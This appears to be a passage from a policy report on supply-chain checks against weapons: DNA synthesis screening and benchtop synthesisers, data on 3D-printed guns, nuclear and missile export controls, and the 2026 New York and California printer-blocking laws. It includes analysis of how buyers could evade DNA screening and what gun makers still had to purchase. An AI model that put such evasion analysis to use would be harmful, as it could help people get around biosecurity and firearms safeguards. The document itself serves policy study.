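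The simple model assumes that a project needs something from every supplier, so each supplier adds a chance of discovery. That doesn't fit DNA orders well, because someone who needs a single product can choose the supplier, and may need only one that doesn't check orders. A market with more suppliers gives that buyer more choice without adding to the risk of discovery.

IFP describes a model that accounts for this. In it, an imagined buyer may give up before ordering, find a provider that doesn't screen, or get past one that does. If a provider stops the order, it may report the buyer. If it doesn't, the buyer can try again. Raising the share of providers that screen from 10% to 20% has almost no benefit, but the benefits grow quickly above 50 to 60%. IFP's target is 80%.

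The benefit of extending screening to more providers grows as coverage rises. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders at the providers that use it, a buyer makes up to three attempts, and half of all refusals end the effort. If the buyer picks providers at random, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the chance of success from 95% to 90%. Raising it from 80% to 90% lowers the chance from 42% to 30%, because a buyer who is refused is likely to meet another provider that screens. These figures are also illustrative, and the chances of success would be higher if the buyer knew which providers to avoid.

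For that reason, IFP wants buyers to remain unsure who screens. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because car thieves usually steal more than once. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, someone who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one of those, compared with 2% for someone who steals a single car. A person who needs one DNA order is more like the second thief, so deterring them would take a much higher chance of being caught.

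IFP reports early work on a clearinghouse that would compare orders across the industry. IFP also suggests that a shared system for verifying customers could reveal suspicious patterns that no single company would see.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it from a provider, much as a desktop printer lets a designer make parts instead of ordering them from a moulding company. The laboratory gets its DNA sooner and can keep its sequences confidential. NTI expected both advantages to attract customers, but warned that the added privacy could let someone make dangerous DNA undetected. It also noted that a person who obtained the DNA would still face significant technical hurdles.

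NTI based its report on more than 30 interviews, including several with companies that make the machines. It recommended moving the check from DNA suppliers to the machines' manufacturers. The manufacturer would verify customers before selling to them and continue to verify users afterwards. Where feasible, the machine would send each sequence to the manufacturer for screening before making it.

At the time, no government had formal rules for the machines, and only some manufacturers had safeguards. The US government revised its guidance for DNA providers in October 2023, partly because benchtop machines were spreading (Federal Register, 2023). The new guidance recommended that manufacturers check both sequences and customers, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains, but it remained voluntary. A 2024 framework went further by restricting where federally funded researchers could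 buy. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that it still set no mandatory rules for providers, manufacturers or customers outside federally funded research.

The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements, which will take full effect in October 2027:

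- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders, and store their records for eight years or more.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

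A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. For the researchers it covers, the policy restores much of the check that benchtop machines could remove, because someone other than the user must approve each job.

The policy doesn't cover companies, laboratories and individuals that use private money. NTI says that suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also change the policy without Congress's approval.

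Another gap is that the policy applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that this leaves many older ones in use that someone could misuse (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, in a Chinese science newspaper). The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but doesn't require it. It's also unclear whether NIST will have the money to do its part. IFP had warned in June that adding controls to thousands of machines already in use would be far harder than building them in from the start, and that nobody was working full-time on the problem.

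Lawmakers are considering broader rules. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require gene synthesis providers to screen all orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The EU Biotech Act would impose screening and reporting duties that extend to benchtop equipment (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). It was still a proposal on 7 October, when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026).

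National rules can still influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US conditions for market access may spread screening to other countries through economic incentives. In one small example, IFP reports that a German provider adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### Ignorant designers and unseen users

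Designers can use a printed part without knowing about suppliers because nobody has to sell them that part. But this also means no seller can ask the user what it is for, a drawback that doesn't appear in a bill of materials.

The fixed parts list makes this conflict worse, because the standard items that best suit a domain-restricted AI are also the ones that sellers are least likely to question. The AI can easily produce a design that uses only printed parts and common hardware, and the user can easily build it unnoticed.

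A human designer is also a check, since an engineer can refuse to draw something alarming. Drexler's architecture deliberately removes this check by giving its design modules no information about who the customer is. Somebody else would have to judge the customer's story before the task reaches the modules. The system's operators could verify users and record their requests, much as a DNA provider does, without teaching the modules anything about people.

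Printing doesn't have to remove the supplier check, because the design system's knowledge doesn't determine where the user gets the object made. If an AI designs a housing for printing, the user can print it in their garage or send the same file to a service bureau. The bureau knows who placed the order and where it sent the part. Its staff normally examine the file anyway, or run software on it, to find walls that are too thin to print.

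A printing bureau can check whether a part will print much more easily than it can work out what the part is for. DNA providers can compare an order with sequences known to be dangerous, but the shape of a bracket or a tube seldom reveals its purpose. A bureau that tried to investigate every unclear part would soon be overwhelmed. If it printed 100,000 different parts a year and questioned one in 200, it would have to investigate 500, nearly all of them harmless.

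Part consolidation could help the bureau. When six companies make the pieces of a housing, each sees only its own piece, but a bureau that prints the consolidated housing sees how the motor, bearing and hoses fit together. The project has fewer suppliers, so `n` falls in the model, but `p` rises for the bureau because it knows more. This works only if someone looks at the file with that question in mind, and a customer with trade secrets may not want anyone to.

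Checking customers may be more practical than interpreting the shapes they order. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a DNA customer from $14.04 to $1.18, and the checks were at least as accurate as a human reviewer's. A printing bureau would have less information to check, because the buyer of a plastic bracket rarely has a publication history or a university laboratory. It could still confirm the customer's identity and keep the design file with the invoice, which would give investigators a record to compare later.

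Bureaus would face the same commercial pressure as DNA providers, since careful ones would lose business to those that asked no questions. Anyone with a suitable printer could also avoid the check easily. The operator of the design system could prevent some of this by sending finished files straight to an approved bureau instead of to the user. MOSIS worked similarly, since its office held the designs and dealt with the factories. Under this arrangement, users would wait longer for their parts, pay more and depend on the bureau for repairs. That would be hard to justify for pump housings, but would make more sense for a system that can design inherently dangerous things.

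Suppliers can run their ordinary checks on the motor, bearing and screws if people do the buying. When a hospital's purchasing department orders the parts for a pump, the sellers deal with a known institution, and their invoices record what it bought. The AI needs only the parts' dimensions, so it can design the pump without knowing the market, while the suppliers still know who the user is. This depends on the user having a purchasing department or being willing to go through one.

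## Printed weapons: what the evidence shows

A seller can question an order only if the person making a dangerous object has to order something. Firearms provide the best-documented evidence of how far printing lets people avoid placing orders, because police record the guns they recover. Nuclear and missile programmes are mostly secret, so the debate about them relies much more on argument.

### Home-made guns in the United States

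The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) counts privately made firearms, which are guns made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer. Newspapers often call them ghost guns because most have no serial number. Police normally ask ATF to trace a recovered gun through dealers' records to its first buyer. This rarely works for privately made guns, but ATF asks police to submit the details anyway so that it can count the guns.

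According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, police recovered and reported 1,629 home-made guns in 2017, 8,504 in 2020 and 27,490 in 2023. ATF thinks the rise is partly real and partly due to police getting better at recognising these guns, and that many more go unreported. Even so, the 54,722 reported in 2022 and 2023 were only about 4% of the nearly 1.3 million trace requests that the Justice Department gives for those years.

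None of these figures shows how many of the guns were printed. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) points out that the federal report did not specify this. At first, most of the home-made guns police encountered came from commercial kits, and printed ones became more common later. ATF improved its system for reporting printed guns only in August 2024, after the period these figures cover.

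The growth had also nearly stopped by then, since the total for 2022 was already 27,232. Both totals include add-on devices that federal law treats as firearms although they can't fire anything on their own. ATF counted 2,924 of these in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Without them, the total fell about 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674. Some of the devices are printed, so this drop doesn't mean that printing declined.

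### Fewer kits, more printed guns

Someone who makes a gun from a kit has to buy the kit, so the government can regulate its seller. In 2022 ATF began requiring serial numbers, background checks and age verification for kits. Lawsuits and state bans added to the pressure, and Polymer80, once the leading kit maker, went out of business in 2024, according to TRT World's *Untraceable 3D-printed weapons may soon surpass 'ghost guns' on US streets*. Everytown (2025) calculated from police records that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Everytown is a gun control group that campaigned against the company, so it has an interest in crediting the campaign, but one would expect a fall when a major supplier faces new rules and then closes.

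Printed guns became more common over the same years. A few police forces count them separately:

| Place | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 US cities | 32 in 2020 | 325 in 2024 |
| New York City | 33 in 2023 | 123 in 2024 |
| New Zealand | 2 in 2022 | 87 in 2025, up to December |

The American figures are from Everytown's data, reported in Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), and the New Zealand figures are from the Otago Daily Times' *'Definite increase'*. Everytown describes the rise in the 20 cities as nearly 1,000%, but the starting number was very small. Cities that have kept such records for five years may also have already had an unusual problem with printed guns when they started.

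Printed guns may have made up about a quarter of the ghost guns seized in New York in 2024. Police there seized 304 ghost guns between January and 10 August, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). At that pace, the year's total would have been about 500, including the 123 printed guns. The counts of ghost guns and printed guns may use different definitions, and New York is unlikely to be typical of the country.

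By 10 August this year, New York police had seized 199 ghost guns, more than in the same period of 2025 but about a third fewer than in 2024. A police spokesperson credited enforcement, lawsuits against manufacturers and retailers, and laws restricting shipments into the city, but said that printed guns were still increasing. If so, the restrictions had much less effect on printed guns than on guns that people had to order.

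David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, told NPR that printed guns were increasing fastest in places with the strongest gun laws, and had mattered less where guns were easier to get. This suggests that many people print guns because they can't easily buy them. Ordinary guns are still far more common in every place that publishes figures. In New Zealand, 87 of the 6,760 firearms that police seized in 2025, or about 1.3%, were printed.

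### Other countries and academic datasets

Canada's national figures, like the American ones, don't separate printed guns from other privately made guns. Police there seized about 140 privately made guns in 2019, 487 in 2022 and 363 in 2023, according to Global News' *Untraceable 3D-printed ‘ghost guns’ seized, Toronto police charge suspect* (2026).

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by collecting individual cases. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, an analysis from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, draws on 165 cases recorded between 2013 and March 2024. Each is a report of an arrest, raid or discovery involving a printed gun or part of one. Stefan Schaufelbühl and three colleagues examined 186 cases, mostly in North America, Europe and Oceania. According to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, theirs is one of several studies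 that found a steep rise since 2021.

These datasets are good evidence that the practice has spread to many countries. They are less useful for measuring how common it is, because much of the information comes from the press, and journalists may report a printed gun where they would ignore an ordinary one. Cases also vary in size, from a single unfinished part to a workshop full of guns.

The European Union has no reliable total either. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on combating firearms trafficking and other firearms-related offences* (2026) warns that 3D printing makes guns easier to produce, but it also describes a "major data gap" on illegal firearms in general. The Commission's review board rejected an earlier draft of the supporting assessment in May 2025, partly because it lacked robust evidence of the problem's scale and urgency. The proposal would require member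 states to record seizures in a common format and send the data to Europol, the EU's police agency. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost of adapting the national databases at €10.8 million.

### What gun makers still had to buy

Printed guns are rarely printed in full. In the cases Schaufelbühl and colleagues studied, the guns typically combined printed parts with others, and some cases involved only separate components. Toronto police told Global News that ghost guns usually contain a mixture of commercially available and privately made parts. In New Zealand, police searched the home of a man who had been printing gun parts and found a shopping list of parts he did not have. They had not found a complete gun, so the offence he admitted was attempted manufacture, and he was sentenced to three years in prison.

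The New Zealand police found the man through his messages to an associate, and the Toronto arrest followed a report about an online advertisement. Neither investigation seems to have started with a seller becoming suspicious of a buyer. Someone who makes guns for other people has to find customers, which still gives investigators a chance to discover the business, but someone who makes one gun for private use doesn't create that opportunity.

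In the trafficking cases that ATF studied from 2017 to 2021, straw purchasers, who buy guns from licensed dealers on behalf of someone else, appeared in 39.5% of all cases. They appeared in 11% of the cases involving home-made guns, while 62.5% of those cases involved people making guns without a licence, so home workshops had largely replaced gun shops as the source. Kits were probably more important than printers in those years, but a printer takes this change further because the maker doesn't need a kit company.

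The FGC-9, a partly printed gun whose design was first published in 2020, is among the models that police seize most often, according to *Daring AM*, a column in the trade publication 3DPrint.com. Its designer lived in Germany and intended it for people in countries with strict gun laws. Rajan Basra of King's College London has studied his online messages and motives. The designer planned the gun around what people under those laws could still obtain. Printing let him avoid regulated suppliers, but he still had to know what the law restricted and what ordinary shops sold.

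A domain-restricted AI without market knowledge could not have made the same choices on its own. It might have designed something that needed a restricted part, just as it might design a pump around a 7.3-millimetre bearing. This is some reason to withhold that knowledge from such a system. However, a user could give it a fixed list of obtainable parts, and the system could not recognise that the user had chosen them to get around the law.

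### The argument that printing weakens export controls

Countries that want nuclear weapons usually need specialised equipment from abroad. Other governments restrict its export and watch for attempts to buy it, so each purchase can reveal a secret programme. Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe argued in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015) that printing could undermine this system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

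1. A country with a suitable printer could make some restricted parts at home instead of importing them.
2. The design files can cross a border electronically, where no customs officer will inspect them.
3. The printer follows the file, so the country needs fewer of the skilled machinists who used to make such parts.
4. A programme with fewer imports and smaller workshops is harder for other countries to detect.

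They described this as a future danger that governments should prepare for. Grant Christopher made a related argument about the law in *3D Printing: A Challenge to Nuclear Export Controls* (2015). Export-control lists name particular goods and some of the kinds of machine that can make them. If a printer can make a listed part but is not itself listed, a country may be able to import the printer without a licence and then make the part.

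The second step differs most from ordinary machining. Governments have long worried about exports of drawings, but a factory that receives a drawing still has to work out how to make the part. A print file already contains many of these manufacturing decisions. How much work this saves depends on whether the same file produces the same part on another machine.

### Why a printer is not enough for a nuclear weapon

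A printer can shape material but can't produce the nuclear explosive material that every nuclear weapon needs. Countries make that material in large industrial plants, and international inspectors track it in most of the world. Printing could therefore help only with equipment for those plants or with other parts of the weapon. The country would still need suitable feedstock, and few companies make powders for demanding metal parts. In the simple detection model, those companies would be the well-placed suppliers, which learn more than most about what the customer is building.

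Even with a good file, the country would also have to test whether its own printer made good enough parts, because closely matched printers can differ, as Schur's titanium tests showed. A secret programme could not easily ask the printer's maker for help. It might accept more failures than NASA does, but each failure would use up time and material.

The oldest objection, that designing weapons takes skill, predates the metal printing industry. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with weapon designers to argue that designers rely on tacit knowledge to judge whether a new weapon will work. They argued that a country can't get this knowledge just by acquiring documents, because people learn it through practice and can't fully put it into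 words or diagrams. Soviet spies obtained detailed information from the wartime American project, but Soviet scientists still needed several years of their own work before their first test in 1949.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

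Kroenig and Volpe's third step only partly answers this objection. A file can replace some of a machinist's skill in making a shape, but someone still has to keep the printer working properly, which is a newer skill that also comes from practice, and someone has to judge whether the design is good. A printer can't help with that judgement. An AI design system might, since programs like Noyron already put some of engineers' experience into rules. Because that help would come from better design software, it would weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument even if 3D printing didn't exist. The evidence so far suggests the effect is limited, since Noyron's developer still relied on experienced rocket engineers.

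Kolja Brockmann and Robert Kelley examined these questions in a 2018 report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Kelley had worked in the American nuclear weapons complex and as an international inspector. Both took printing's challenge to export controls seriously, especially because files are so easy to send. But they wrote that printing could help make certain controlled parts, not a complete nuclear weapon or missile. Users would still need an advanced machine, good feedstock, equipment for finishing and measuring the parts, and experience with all of these.

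Each position could be right about a different group of countries. A country with an established aerospace industry already has the skills and most of the equipment, so printing might help it replace a few imports that would otherwise attract attention. Other countries would gain less because they would have to import the printer, the powder and the expertise.

### Missiles and rocket engines

Printing has made more difference to rockets than to nuclear weapons. A missile programme could print combustion chambers for the same reasons civil companies do. Twenty years ago, even a large manufacturer would have found it very difficult to develop methane engines as quickly as LEAP 71 did.

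The maker of a printed engine can still need help from several other organisations, as LEAP 71 did with its aerospike. Relativity Space went back to outside suppliers for some of its largest structures. That decision was largely commercial, and a government trying to avoid detection might accept a slower or more expensive printed part. But it would still need electronics from specialised factories, and it would have to fly a missile to find out whether it worked. Other countries can often observe a flight test, even if they didn't detect the manufacturing.

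### Civil or military?

In *Dual-Use Distinguishability* (2019), Volpe shifted the emphasis of the argument to whether outsiders can tell civil equipment from military equipment. When they can, this eases the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself alarm neighbours who can't tell whether it plans to attack. Volpe argued that printing makes the two kinds of equipment harder to distinguish in nuclear programmes. A country can have good civil reasons to buy advanced printers and train people to use them, and the same machines and people could later help a weapons programme.

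This version avoids most of the objections to the 2015 argument because it requires only that civil programmes adopt the equipment. It doesn't require a printer to make the explosive material, or printing to be cheaper or better than machining. Civil programmes have already adopted the equipment. In 2021, for example, a commercial reactor in Alabama started running with printed brackets from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That use was peaceful, but a less trusted country that developed the same ability might worry its neighbours.

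When a country imports a specialised machine, an analyst can sometimes infer what it is for. An analyst can infer much less from a printer because it can make so many things, just as a feedstock seller can't tell what a spool of plastic will become. But governments also judge intentions from inspections, satellite pictures, intercepted messages and a country's past behaviour, so printing removes one clue among many. Nobody has measured how useful that clue was.

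### How the predictions have fared

Several of these predictions are now more than ten years old. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strong for some and nearly absent for others.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People will print guns to avoid licensed sellers | Correct, with steep rises from small numbers in several countries |
| Printed guns will overtake kit guns in the United States | Unclear, since no published national count separates them |
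| Countries will use printing to get around nuclear export controls | No well-documented public case |
| Printing will make advanced rocket engines easier to produce | Largely correct for civil engines, with specialist help |
| Civil and military programmes will be harder to tell apart | Plausible, since both use printers, but the effect on mistrust is unmeasured |

The lack of a known nuclear case is weak evidence that printing is harmless, because a country that succeeded would try to hide it and one that failed might never attract attention. It does count against the idea that printing would quickly lead to many new nuclear programmes, since so many would be hard to hide. Firearms are easier to judge. The number of 3D printers worldwide grew from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to a trade association executive quoted by ABC News, yet police forces that count printed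 guns still find dozens or hundreds a year.

### What happened to each supply chain

Printing changed the supply chain for firearms. Makers can bypass licensed dealers and kit companies, relying instead on a printer, feedstock, ordinary purchases and files from the internet. The sellers of these goods are harder to regulate because nearly all their customers are harmless. Many people who get a printed gun still have a supplier, the person who printed it.

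Printing has shortened the supply chain for missile engines, where it can replace many separately made parts. Missile makers still need most of their other suppliers, and they still need to test. Printing has had less visible effect on nuclear weapons. It may have replaced a few imported parts in programmes that outsiders cannot examine, but it cannot supply the explosive material or the designers' experience.

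The danger of giving an AI system supply-chain knowledge therefore differs between guns and nuclear weapons. The facts about suppliers that a gun designer needs are fairly few and mostly public, so withholding them would delay a determined user only slightly. A nuclear programme needs to know which companies make rare equipment, what questions they ask and which governments are watching them. A printer can't provide such detailed knowledge of how people and institutions behave.

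## Controls on printers, files and materials

If fewer sellers see an order, a government can try to move the check elsewhere by requiring printers to block certain jobs, restricting design files, or requiring licences for industrial machines and powders. New York and California both passed laws in 2026 aimed at printers. Most of these controls depend on somebody having already identified the dangerous object, which is a weakness if AI systems produce new designs.

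### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's printer rules into law on 27 May 2026 as part of a budget bill. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 93 to 47 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). It also covered liquor licences and car insurance, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the printer rules.

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) describes "blocking technology", which stops a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Illegal parts include a gun's major components and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The definition of a printer also covers computer-controlled milling machines.

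The requirement takes effect in stages:

1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, three state bodies convene a working group of experts in printing, AI, firearms regulation and other subjects.
2. Within a year of convening, the group recommends minimum standards for the technology.
3. Within nine months of receiving the recommendations, the state's criminal justice agency issues rules.
4. One year later, nobody may sell or deliver a printer in New York without the technology.

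If every stage takes as long as the law allows, the ban will begin three years after the law takes effect. That would be around the summer of 2029, since *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* gives the summer of 2026 as the expected effective date. But if the working group reports that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the agency doesn't have to issue rules unless the group changes its mind.

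The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the ban on selling printers without blocking technology. The attorney general can go to court to stop illegal sales, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Gunsmiths who hold both a state and a federal licence can still buy a printer without the technology if they write to the attorney general, who checks both licences and authorises the sale. This exception is a traditional supplier check, because a person finds out who the buyer is before the sale.

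### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires nothing of printer makers yet. Everything depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards:

- By 1 July 2027, California's Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology.
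- If ASTM publishes one, and it demonstrates that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own guidance or regulations.
- One year after that, it becomes illegal to sell a printer that doesn't meet the department's minimum standards.
- If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

If the department finds a suitable standard at its first check, in July 2027, and takes the full 24 months, the ban would begin in July 2030. If the standard appeared just before the 2029 deadline, the ban could begin as late as the middle of 2032. If ASTM never publishes one, the ban may never begin. Volunteer committees that usually include manufacturers write ASTM's standards, so companies that would have to obey the ban can help decide whether it takes effect. The department may borrow from another state's rules, such as New York's, but only after ASTM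 has published a suitable standard.

The bill was much stricter in June, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analysed it. That version included a fixed start date of 1 December 2029, a public list of approved printers and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It also made it a crime to disable the blocking technology to make guns. The final version has none of these provisions and makes the sale unlawful without setting a penalty.

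Lawmakers also dropped an exemption for printers sold only to aerospace, car and other engineering companies. The final law exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, although the department can add exceptions. A company that prints rocket engines might therefore need a printer that checks every file for gun designs.

TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* reports that Colorado and Washington are pursuing similar measures.

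### How a printer could recognise a gun

Software can compare a file with a library of known gun designs. New York's law lets the state build such a library, including scans of guns police have seized, and share it under restrictions with printer makers and software developers. The June version of California's bill required the software to detect modified copies of known files too. *SAMS* (2026), a research project on finding errors and tampering in part files, interprets the California requirement as this kind of matching.

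Software can also analyse the shape itself, measuring features such as dimensions and curves to estimate how closely the object resembles a gun part. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph, according to ABC News. In principle, the software could recognise a design that isn't in any library if it looks enough like those the software was trained on.

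An early study, *C3PO* (2018), considered two ways for software to detect weapons. The first was to convert the instructions that a computer sends to the printer into pictures and check them before printing began. The second was to record the object with cameras in the printer as it was printed, and stop the job once the software was confident that the object was a weapon. Using cameras avoids storing and processing a very large file, but the printer has already made part of the object by the time it stops.

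Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told ABC News that "Geometric search is mature". The company would benefit from a law that required such software, but its claim is plausible for finding similar parts in a collection, where an engineer can choose from ten candidates. Blocking prints is harder because the software has to decide without an engineer checking the results.

Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, also says the technology exists. Several of the cases it described to the committee involved teenagers who had printed guns at home. A printer that blocks well-known gun files might stop a teenager who has downloaded one, even if it wouldn't stop an expert.

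### False alarms, evasion and privacy

Ordinary machines and guns share many simple shapes. TechRadar mentions tubes, brackets and levers as parts that software could mistake for gun parts. The printed housing of the small water pump has two tubes and a motor bracket.

Because nearly all print jobs are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms could mean that most blocked jobs are harmless too. The share of blocked jobs that really are guns is:

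`share = (d × g) / (d × g + f × h)`

Here `g` is the number of gun jobs, `h` is the number of harmless jobs, `d` is the share of gun jobs that the software blocks, and `f` is the share of harmless jobs that it blocks. Suppose people send 10 million jobs to printers, including 100 for guns, and the software blocks 95 of the gun jobs.

| Harmless jobs blocked by mistake | Number | Share of blocked jobs that are guns |
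|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 49% |

These invented numbers show how a system can be right 99.9% of the time even though most of what it blocks is ordinary parts such as pump housings. The June version of the California bill required standards for both false alarms and missed guns, and barred the state from demanding a perfect detection rate. The final law leaves such details to ASTM and the department.

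A false alarm also causes more trouble at a printer than at a service bureau, where an employee can look at the drawing, ask a question and release the job. Neither state's law gives users a way to appeal when a printer blocks a job, although later rules could add one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes blocking altogether. EFF (2026) argues that countless different objects can perform the few simple mechanical functions of a gun, whereas a banknote has one specific design. Software that looks only for known files will therefore miss many guns, while looser matching of shapes will block more lawful prints. EFF expects determined people to find ways around the restriction while law-abiding users put up with it. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, agrees that blocking won't work and told ABC News that the legislation was "more of a political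 statement than anything else", although his association supports it.

EFF also objects that the software would surveil every print. This is more serious if the check runs on the manufacturer's server, because the manufacturer can then see each customer's unreleased products. Running the check inside the printer can keep the design in the workshop, but the printer needs enough computing power and regular updates. California's June version also allowed printers that accept files only from one approved program, and EFF worries that companies would use such requirements to shut out competitors.

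In April, EFF criticised an earlier draft of New York's law. The final version addresses one of its complaints by exempting licensed gunsmiths. It addresses another only in part, by letting the working group declare blocking infeasible. EFF had warned that sceptical experts could at best delay the requirement until another company claimed to have solved the problem, and that could still happen under the final law.

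### Rules on design files

Governments can also restrict the files. New York's law makes it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute blueprints for printing illegal guns. The Australian Capital Territory banned possession of such blueprints after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, according to Head Topics' *ACT Outlaws 3D Printed Gun Blueprints Amid Rising Illegal Firearm Concerns*. California relies more on civil lawsuits, which people can bring against anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to a person in the state who lacks the right licence or official role. In 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring an export licence for posting certain ready-to-print gun files online, because people abroad could download them.

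Developers of blocking software need copies of gun files so that the software can recognise them. AB 2047 therefore protects people who share gun files only to build or test blocking technology, and New York restricts who may use its library. EFF fears that journalists, researchers and artists would not have similar protection. It says the draft New York law would have let prosecutors charge them with a felony for sharing a file, even if nobody intended to make a gun.

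File-sharing sites can also screen what people upload. In July 2025 Thingiverse, one of the largest sites for printable designs, announced automated detection of gun files after pressure from the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg. A site has more information to work with than a printer does, because uploaders usually add a title, a description and pictures, and other users comment. But it can screen only what people choose to publish there.

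US courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers such files. The California committee summarises three older cases. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated source code, the text that programmers write, as expressive, but not the machine code that a computer runs. It later withdrew that opinion. Another court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third asked in 2001 whether the code communicated with a person or a computer.

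In 2026 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled on a New Jersey law against distributing printable gun files. The court accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but regarded code as inherently functional, so anyone claiming protection has to show that the code expresses something or communicates ideas. A federal court in Florida followed this reasoning in a case about California's rules and found too little evidence that the gun-making code was expressive.

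These rulings favour the states, but they depend on the evidence about particular files. An article explaining how a printed part works is clearly speech, a file of printer movements is mostly instructions for a machine, and a commented design script falls somewhere in between. The Supreme Court has upheld federal rules on gun kits, but Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that the Court's decision did not address whether code is more like speech or a gun part.

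The mandate to install blocking software could count as compelled speech because it forces companies to include certain code. The committee thought the software was arguably functional rather than expressive, but considered the law uncertain.

A ban on distribution would also not apply if an AI system on a user's own computer designed an object and wrote the print file, because nobody would have uploaded, sold or sent it. A ban on possession could still apply, but the police would need some reason to search the computer.

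### Export controls on metal printers

Desktop printers matter most for guns, while nuclear and missile programmes would need industrial machines. Christopher warned in 2015 that a country could import a printer that was not under export controls and use it to make a part that was. The US Commerce Department partly closed this gap on 6 September 2024 by adding some metal printers to its export control list.

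The new entry covers machines that melt metal in a controlled atmosphere, monitor the process with sensors and correct it automatically during the build. Automatic correction could reduce the kind of faults that Schur found when six organisations used the same model of printer, so the rule focuses on machines that might need less expert help to make good parts. The rule took effect as an interim final rule, so the department could enforce it while still collecting comments. The entry was still on the list in 2025.

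Exporters don't need a licence to send these printers to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Governments used to agree on most export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that makes decisions by consensus. Russia is a member, and consensus has been hard to reach since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies have therefore added matching entries to their own lists. The European Union added metal printers and some related materials in an update that took effect in November 2025.

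A licence application restores much of what a supplier check provides, even if the official doesn't know what shapes the printer will make. But the check happens only once, and the owner can then print anything. American rules can require another licence to send the printer to a third country, but they don't require one for each new part.

Export controls also do not restrict sales within a country, so they cannot keep printers from countries that make their own. HBD, which printed LEAP 71's largest engine, builds its metal printers in Shanghai, so a Chinese customer would not need an American or European licence to buy one.

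### Powder and filament

Export lists also cover some high-performance metal alloys in powder form. Controlling powder has an advantage over controlling printers because a printer's owner has to keep buying powder. A printer sold ten years ago, before any of these rules existed, still needs new powder, so the powder maker or a licensing official gets another chance to ask what the powder is for. The control is weaker if the owner can buy from a domestic company or has stored enough powder for the whole project.

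Plastic filament is too widely used for licences to be practical, but one local government is trying to control it through the courts. San Diego County sued a filament manufacturer in October 2026, alleging that it deliberately marketed its product to Californians for making illegal guns. The Los Angeles Times article *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) reports that the company did not respond to requests for comment. The court has yet to decide the case, and the federal appeals court that covers California has grown more hostile to gun control lawsuits.

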